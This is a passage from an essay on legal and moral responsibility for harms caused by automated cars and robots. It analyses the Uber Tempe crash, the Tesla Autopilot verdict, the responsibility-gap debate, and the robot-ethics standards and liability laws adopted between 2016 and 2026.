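The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier movements, so it kept treating her as stationary or as something travelling along the next lane. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such people, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

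Uber's engineers had also programmed the software to suppress braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber wanted the delay to prevent violent stops for false alarms, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

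Even then, the system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Because it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it could not have reached full braking in time even without the pause.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. They had solved both problems by December 2018, when Uber resumed testing. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors and so probably overstates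 how well the system would have performed. In Uber's own simulation of newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the point of impact.

Little of this fits Matthias's responsibility gap. In the NTSB's account, the behaviour that mattered most came from Uber's engineers rather than from anything the car had learned on the road. They had specified the one-second pause, the braking limits and the discarding of old positions, and they could explain why.

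### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Vasquez had much more control than the hospital supervisor. She had a clear view of Herzberg throughout the 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Some nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. That distance is generous because the officer knew what to look for, but Vasquez would have needed far less to avoid the crash.

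In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the backup driver of the autonomous Uber looked down 23 times. Records showed her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program and the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat.

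Uber's failures had begun months earlier. Its testing group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. In the autumn of 2017 Uber cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It filmed each operator but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine.

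Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB regarded her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. After 18 cases, Uber had good reason to expect that another operator would look away, even though it could not have known who or when.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, so its findings did not settle who would be held responsible for the death.

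Meyer (2019), in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*, reported that Sheila Sullivan Polk, the Yavapai County prosecutor, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office did not explain its reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone: "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen." The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's one job had been to keep her eyes on the road.

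Both were right. Vasquez isn't a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash by doing her job. But the people who removed the second operator, didn't watch the recordings and suppressed the brakes also made the crash more likely, and only she was criminally charged.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, also raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in such a situation. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to avoid the crash by responding to it. This would be a strong defence for a customer who had been promised an alert whenever the car needed help, but it is weaker for a test operator who was instructed to watch the road all the time with her hands just above the wheel.

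### The Autopilot verdict

Tesla's case involved an ordinary customer, George McGee. In April 2019 he was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance feature Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

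McGee had settled a lawsuit over the death before the trial, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*, so the jury heard a case against Tesla alone. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame, not Autopilot. A similar defence had helped it before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to a commentary from Marquette Law School, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, had only been standing by the road. Before their trial, the judge refused to throw out the most important claims that Tesla's car was defective.

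In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

Some reports put the verdict at $329 million instead of $243 million because they include the full compensation for the injury, not just Tesla's share. The jury set that compensation at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for 33% of it, about $42.6 million, which is the sum of the two awards above. Adding the $200 million in punitive damages brings Tesla's total to roughly $243 million.

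Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo say the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, September 2026). Tesla says McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 9 November 2026).

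Tesla's argument is persuasive if a driver's carelessness has nothing to do with the car's design, but much less so if the design makes carelessness more likely. Uber's 18 offenders suggest that people supervising a car that mostly drives itself will sometimes reach for a phone, and a maker that can expect this should arguably design for it. That doesn't excuse McGee, and the jury didn't clear him of responsibility.

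The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups have backed Tesla's appeal, arguing that the verdict would expand product liability by obliging carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. This is a fair complaint about timing, because a maker could follow every written standard and learn only from a jury what else it had to do. But if following common practice were always enough, an industry could avoid liability by having every company leave out the same safety feature. Murphy and Woods's test of what a panel of experts would conclude after an accident also requires makers to do more than follow the written rules.

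Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit is based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $128 million.

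Drivers of such cars can still face prosecution. Before the Key Largo verdict, prosecutors in California had charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light in December 2019 and killed two people. According to NHPR, this was apparently the first felony case against a motorist using a partly automated driving system.

Factory accidents should raise fewer of these arguments, because the employer usually chooses the robot, arranges the workplace and directs the worker. Murphy mentions on her research group's site that a Swedish company was fined after its robot injured a worker. Deciding whom to fine does not seem to have required a theory of machine agency.

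### How people divide blame

Experiments give some idea of jurors' instincts in such cases. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues gave people descriptions of fatal crashes in which either a human or a machine was the main driver and the other could intervene. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less.

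In Tempe, both the car and the driver made mistakes, since Uber's software misjudged Herzberg and Vasquez failed to step in. Awad and colleagues expected the public to underreact to faults in automated cars. They warned that such cars might not be properly regulated if juries were left to set the safety standards, and suggested that national laws might do better.

The Tesla jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as the company, in line with the experiments, but it also imposed punitive damages on the company. Jurors spend days listening to lawyers and engineers, whereas people in an experiment read a short description. A trial might therefore correct the bias toward blaming the driver, but one verdict can't show whether it does or whether this jury was unusual. Blaming "the machine" in an experiment also differs somewhat from blaming its maker, who can pay damages.

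### Replies to the responsibility gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. On one version of this view, a machine has no right of its own to act. Someone who uses it to pursue her goals lends it her right to act, and so accepts responsibility in advance for what it does. Murphy and Woods's deployment law rests on similar thinking. The view fits the Tempe case well, because Uber was using the car to improve its own product and so would be responsible for whatever the car did.

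The argument works less well for Matthias's robot dog. The parents who switched on the dog were its users, but it would be cruel to tell them they are to blame for their child's injury because they lent a toy their right to act. The argument is better at identifying who should put things right than at showing that anyone behaved badly. With consumer products, it also tends to place responsibility on the customer, who usually knows least about the machine.

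Other philosophers accept that there is a problem but divide it into four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to those affected what happened and why. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get such an explanation from the authorities. In an active responsibility gap, the people who should prevent harm don't know it is their job or can't do it.

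This division is useful because a case can have one gap without the others. Tempe had no culpability gap, because Vasquez and several people at Uber could have acted better. The NTSB supplied a detailed public explanation, though the prosecutors gave none for clearing Uber. The worst gap was in active responsibility before the crash. Uber's head of operations was doing a safety manager's work on top of his own, and Arizona let companies test without first examining their plans for handling risk. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require such plans and have experts evaluate them before granting a permit.

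Other proposals ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that became common in the debate over autonomous weapons. Their supporters think that having a person nearby who can switch the machine off is not enough. On one influential account, a machine must respond to the reasons that matter to the people it serves and affects, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the machine and their own responsibility for it.

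Uber's car probably failed on both counts. Its braking rules reflected Uber's wish to avoid false alarms much more than a pedestrian's interest in a slower impact, at 15 mph instead of 39. Vasquez was the easiest person to trace the crash to, but she didn't control the braking rules or the staffing, and the people who did were not supervising the car.

Matthias had already objected to demands of this kind, using the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a human expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. But people can also exercise control in advance, by limiting where and how a machine operates. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it confined its cars to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in each. It also removed the one-second pause before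 emergency braking, and reported no increase in false alarms at that speed.

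## 2016–2026: Which duties became standards and law

Uber adopted those limits on its own, after its car had killed someone. Since 2016, standards bodies and legislatures have turned many of the duties that roboticists proposed into requirements for other firms. There is good evidence that the British principles of 2010 influenced a few of these requirements. Most of the statutes only resemble the principles, because lawmakers started from older law on products, machines and roads.

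### BS 8611: treating ethical harm as a hazard

The clearest case of influence is BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in April 2016. The University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots* credits the principles with prompting BSI to form the group that drafted it. The university employed Winfield and wrote the document to demonstrate the impact of his research, so it had a reason to emphasize the connection. But Bryson (2016), who observed two or three of the group's meetings, also wrote that the principles had heavily influenced the standard, for example in its inclusion of deception and anthropomorphism as hazards. Two of the standard's opening principles, listed in Process Online's *Official standard for robot ethics released*, repeat rules 1 and 2 almost word for word but omit the national security exception.

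BS 8611 extends the risk assessment used in safety engineering, which lists the ways a machine could injure somebody, to harms such as deception, addiction and loss of privacy. Winfield, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, counts 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Stahl writes in *Pflegeroboter*, a book on care robots, that assessors should review the hazards with the people and animals the robot may affect.

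For each hazard, designers record the risk, a way to reduce it, a comment, and a way to check that the measure works. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article in the trade outlet MachineBuilding.net, quotes two tests for when to stop reducing a risk. A robot's ethical risk should not be higher than that of a human performing the same action, and it should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The second phrase comes from British safety law and fits better here than the similar phrase Müller criticised in rule 2.

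*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) applied the BS 8611 method to an imaginary smart teddy bear. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot* (McGinn, Scott and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a real robot in the radiology department of a European hospital. The team first used an "ethics canvas" to map how the robot would affect people, and found 49 likely effects, 11 ways that failure or misuse could affect the service, and eight measures to deal with them. The BS 8611 assessment then identified nine risks with a high likelihood of occurring and eight more measures, though the additional measures don't prove that fewer patients came to harm.

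An entry for the hospital delivery robot might look like this.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ethical hazard | Patients and staff assume that somebody is always watching the robot |
| Ethical risk | The wireless link drops, a patient stays in the path of an unsupervised robot, and it hurts or frightens her |
| Mitigation | The robot starts braking 0.2 seconds after losing the link and turns on a warning light |
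| Comment | The maker supplies the stop function and the light. The hospital checks its wireless coverage and limits the number of robots per supervisor. A stopped robot must not block a fire door |
| Verification | A technician cuts the link in every corridor and checks that the robot stops within about 0.6 metres. Patients, including some with poor sight, explain what they think the light means |

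The comment has to divide the work between the maker and the hospital, because the standard's table has no column for who must act. The hospital could also make the comparison with a human by checking how often porters with trolleys knock patients down in the same corridors, if anyone has recorded this.

BS 8611 offers guidance and sets no requirements, so nobody can claim to comply with it. BSI published a revision in 2023, after new types of robots had created new ethical hazards. According to BSI (2023), the changes to the hazard table and two clauses should help users identify ethical risks better. BSI intends the guide for managers, operators and systems integrators as well as designers, so it is also meant for hospitals that use robots.

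### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

The other standard with a documented link to the principles is IEEE 7001, which the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021. Winfield chaired the group that drafted it, and *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) quotes rule 4 when discussing what transparency means. But the standard grew out of IEEE's own ethics initiative, and it goes much further than rule 4, under which people should be able to tell that a robot is a machine. Under IEEE 7001, people should also be able to find out why a robot did something.

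The standard defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The table shows how the draft applied the levels for two of these groups to robots.

| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
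| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

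An inspector only has to check whether a feature is present, which is much easier than deciding whether a design is "deceptive". Each level includes the ones below it for investigators but not for users, so a designer could give users the simulation without a separate manual.

A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a hospital robot could comply with only a user manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore thought it misleading to say only that a system complies, and wanted firms to state the level for each group. They left the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment. In their example, an imaginary firm designing cleaning robots for hospitals chooses level 3 for investigators and explains that level 4 is unnecessary because the robots have few behaviours and do not learn. There would be a good case for level 4 in a delivery robot that learned when to brake.

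In 2021, the answers users get at levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art. A language model can now produce such answers fluently, but the standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's actions. A plausible story the model composes afterwards would not meet that definition.

Winfield and Studley (2023) point out in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that standards like these are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. Winfield expected licensing authorities and public buyers to make some of them compulsory in practice. A hospital could do this by refusing to buy robots that don't reach level 2 for investigators. It could not ask for compliance with BS 8611, but it could ask for a copy of the assessment.

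Other standards deal with physical safety. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Winfield and Studley also describe a gap in safety enforcement. In Britain, a care robot in a hospital arguably comes under the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, but no agency oversees the same robot in a private home or investigates its accidents there.

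### Electronic persons and the new product liability directive

In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never proposed such a law. In October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

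The EU instead extended its law on defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes only people and organisations liable. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, also from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to identify one of these parties, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. This gives injured people some of the help that rule 5 was meant to provide.

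Edwards worried in 2010 that a manufacturer might not be able to foresee what a learning robot would do. A court can now consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, if the cause was software under its control or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. This largely answers Matthias's example of the robot dog that learned to gallop, at least for compensation.

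Part of the gap he described remains, because a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so it isn't enough to show that the manufacturer's own engineers didn't foresee the defect.

Under the directive, firms also cannot use contracts to exclude or reduce their liability to an injured person. Google DeepMind's terms prohibit the use of one of its robot models in healthcare. That prohibition would not remove any liability the company had, but it could matter indirectly, because courts consider a product's instructions and reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. Müller's example of a university robot that nobody sells probably falls outside the directive, which applies only to commercial activity.

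These rules cover defective products, so they do little for a patient who wants to sue a hospital for staffing its robots badly. The AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped her with claims based on fault by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

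The argument has continued. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that a Green member of the European Parliament who wanted rules had compared AI with other products: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

Italy has adopted its own AI liability rules without the EU. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree in force since 30 September 2026 that gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a presumption of causation that defendants can rebut, and a direct claim against the liability insurer. The decree also makes it a crime to leave mandatory safeguards or human oversight out of a high-risk AI system when this endangers life, and companies can also be liable. An Italian patient may therefore have an easier claim against her hospital than a patient elsewhere in the EU.

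### The driver's immunity in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in moving responsibility away from the machine's user. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences such as dangerous driving or speeding, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

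The immunity ends if the car issues a "transition demand", a request for the person to take over, and the time allowed for the handover passes. Murphy and Woods's transfer law required something similar, but under the Act a named company must show that the handover works. The Act grew out of the Law Commissions' review of road law, and the resemblance probably comes from similar problems rather than influence.

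The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because Uber's car was a prototype that depended on her attention, and the immunity covers only cars that the government has authorised to drive without a person's attention. McGee would also have remained responsible, because he had to supervise Autopilot. The immunity protects people who have been told by a company that they may stop watching the road. They could still end up in Elish's moral crumple zone at the handover, if the government approves a car that gives a distracted person too little time to take over.

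The Act makes it a crime for the responsible company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they need. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer pays someone injured by a car that was driving itself, so the victim doesn't first have to find out who was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was. The government planned to bring the whole 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

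### Duties before an accident

Rule 3, on safe design, was the closest to existing law. The EU's machinery directive of 2006 already required machines with cable-less controls to stop automatically when they lose communication. Murphy and Woods complained in 2009 that developers did not routinely program robots to cope with lost signals, so in some cases developers were ignoring an existing rule or thought it didn't apply to them.

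The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will replace the directive on 20 January 2027 and deals with autonomous machines more directly. It requires that a failed wireless connection not create a hazardous situation. An autonomous mobile machine must give its supervisor the information needed to watch it and must be unable to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. Machines whose safety functions learn must also record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year, so that makers can show the authorities that the machines conform. Murphy and Woods wanted recorders mainly to explain accidents, but the same data could serve that purpose too.

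The AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Clarke's 2019 principles had given everyone the same fifty instructions. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, document the system, design it to keep logs, and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the logs, and assign competent people to oversee the system. In the case of the delivery robots, the maker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

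According to Mondaq, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A delivery robot would have to meet them only if its AI fell into a high-risk category, for example as a safety component that an outside body has to assess.

The Act's disclosure rule has a lower threshold and has applied since August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The requirement is closer to Etzioni's rule than to rule 4 and, like Etzioni's, does little about a robot dog that begs for paid upgrades. A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. It might not protect a lonely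 customer who spends a little too much every month.

### Registers for drones, cars and humanoids

Rule 5 has become law for particular machines, though cars were registered long before the principles were written. Winfield and Studley report that since November 2019, people in Britain have had to register before they operate a drone and label it with their operator ID. The label identifies the operator, not the maker.

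No country appears to register robots of every kind. China comes closest, with a scheme for humanoid robots launched in May 2026 by a standards committee under its industry ministry. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026), each robot gets a 29-digit code: 2 digits for the country, 4 for the company, 6 for the model and 17 for the individual machine. The rule is "no code, no market access". Makers must recall robots with common defects, and nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped one. By the end of May more than 100 companies had joined and given codes to over 28,000 robots.

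The committee had similar motives to the British drafters, though there is no sign that it borrowed from them. Its chairman, Xie Shaofeng, told Xinhua's Chinese-language service that without a reliable chain of data, it is hard to tell after an accident whether the user made a mistake or the product was defective. The standard therefore covers the robot's whole life. A repairer who replaces a key part must have authorisation, link the part to the code and retest the robot. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* cites an account that the system also collects data such as battery status and joint wear. Such data would help investigators a good deal, but collecting it in a private home would also raise the privacy problem that rule 2 was supposed to address.

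Sources differ on how binding the scheme is. Xinhua's English report describes the duties as mandatory, while its Chinese report from June treats large-scale adoption as the next step, and Biometric Update calls the documents guidelines. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) covers a draft plan from August to develop at least 100 standards by 2028, including some on safety governance.

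The code identifies the maker but not the owner, so an injured bystander would probably need someone with access to the platform to find out who was using the robot. The scheme covers only humanoids, so it would not apply to a delivery robot on wheels.

### The patient's claim

Suppose the hospital is in Germany and bought its twelve delivery robots in March 2027. The date matters because robots that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules. In *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), Eversheds Sutherland expects the two regimes to run side by side for some time. The country also matters because each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October 2026, but Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

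The patient would sue the maker first. As under the old directive, she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but she does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Her compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm, such as a lasting fear of walking in the corridor. If a supplier's faulty software caused the defect, she can sue the supplier as well.

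She has a good chance of proving the defect without understanding the robot's software. If she shows that the robot violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that it was defective. The Machinery Regulation contains such requirements, and they apply here because the robot kept moving after its wireless connection failed. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, but that is harder to show here, because a robot that was never programmed to stop was arguably working as designed. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect, and being knocked down is typical of a robot that doesn't stop. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

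Before the maker has to disclose anything, the patient must present enough facts to make her claim plausible. A witness who saw the robot keep moving, together with the hospital's record of the lost link, would probably be enough. The court could then order the maker to hand over evidence such as:

- the robot's log for the minutes around the accident
- the results of any tests of what the robot does when the link drops
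- the risk assessment
- the instructions on how many robots one person can supervise
- reports of similar accidents elsewhere

The order must be necessary and proportionate, so she would be unlikely to get all of the source code, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that under the German Act the court can also order third parties to disclose evidence. The company that installed the wireless network could therefore have to produce its coverage survey, although its refusal would not count against the maker. If the robot never kept a log, the court cannot order its disclosure, and she would need the presumptions, including one for claimants who face excessive technical difficulty but can show that a defect is likely.

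The manufacturer will probably blame the hospital's staffing, but the directive keeps it fully liable to the patient even if someone else's conduct contributed to the damage. Only the patient's own fault could reduce her award, and she was not at fault for walking slowly along a hospital corridor.

She could also sue the hospital, but not as a manufacturer unless it had substantially modified the robots. Otherwise, she would have to show under ordinary German law that the hospital had failed to take proper care, for example by having one person watch twelve robots in a building with patchy coverage. She would have a weak claim against the supervisor, who could not have stopped the robot.

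In England the patient would face the same two main opponents, and her case would be slightly harder. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the old European directive into British law, also makes the maker strictly liable for a defective product, but she would get none of the new presumptions. English courts do make the parties disclose documents that damage their own case, and a judge may draw conclusions from a suspicious gap. British machinery rules still require machines to stop when communication fails, and a failure to stop would be strong evidence of a defect.

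The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether software and AI should count as products. Its final report is expected in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The outcome matters less for this patient than for someone harmed by a program alone, because a delivery robot is a physical product whether or not its software counts as one.

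She would claim negligence against the English hospital, which would also be liable for any carelessness by the supervisor, its employee. If the court found both the maker and the hospital liable, she could collect the full damages from either. The two would then have to divide the damages, and the hospital's share would probably depend on what the maker had told it about lost links.
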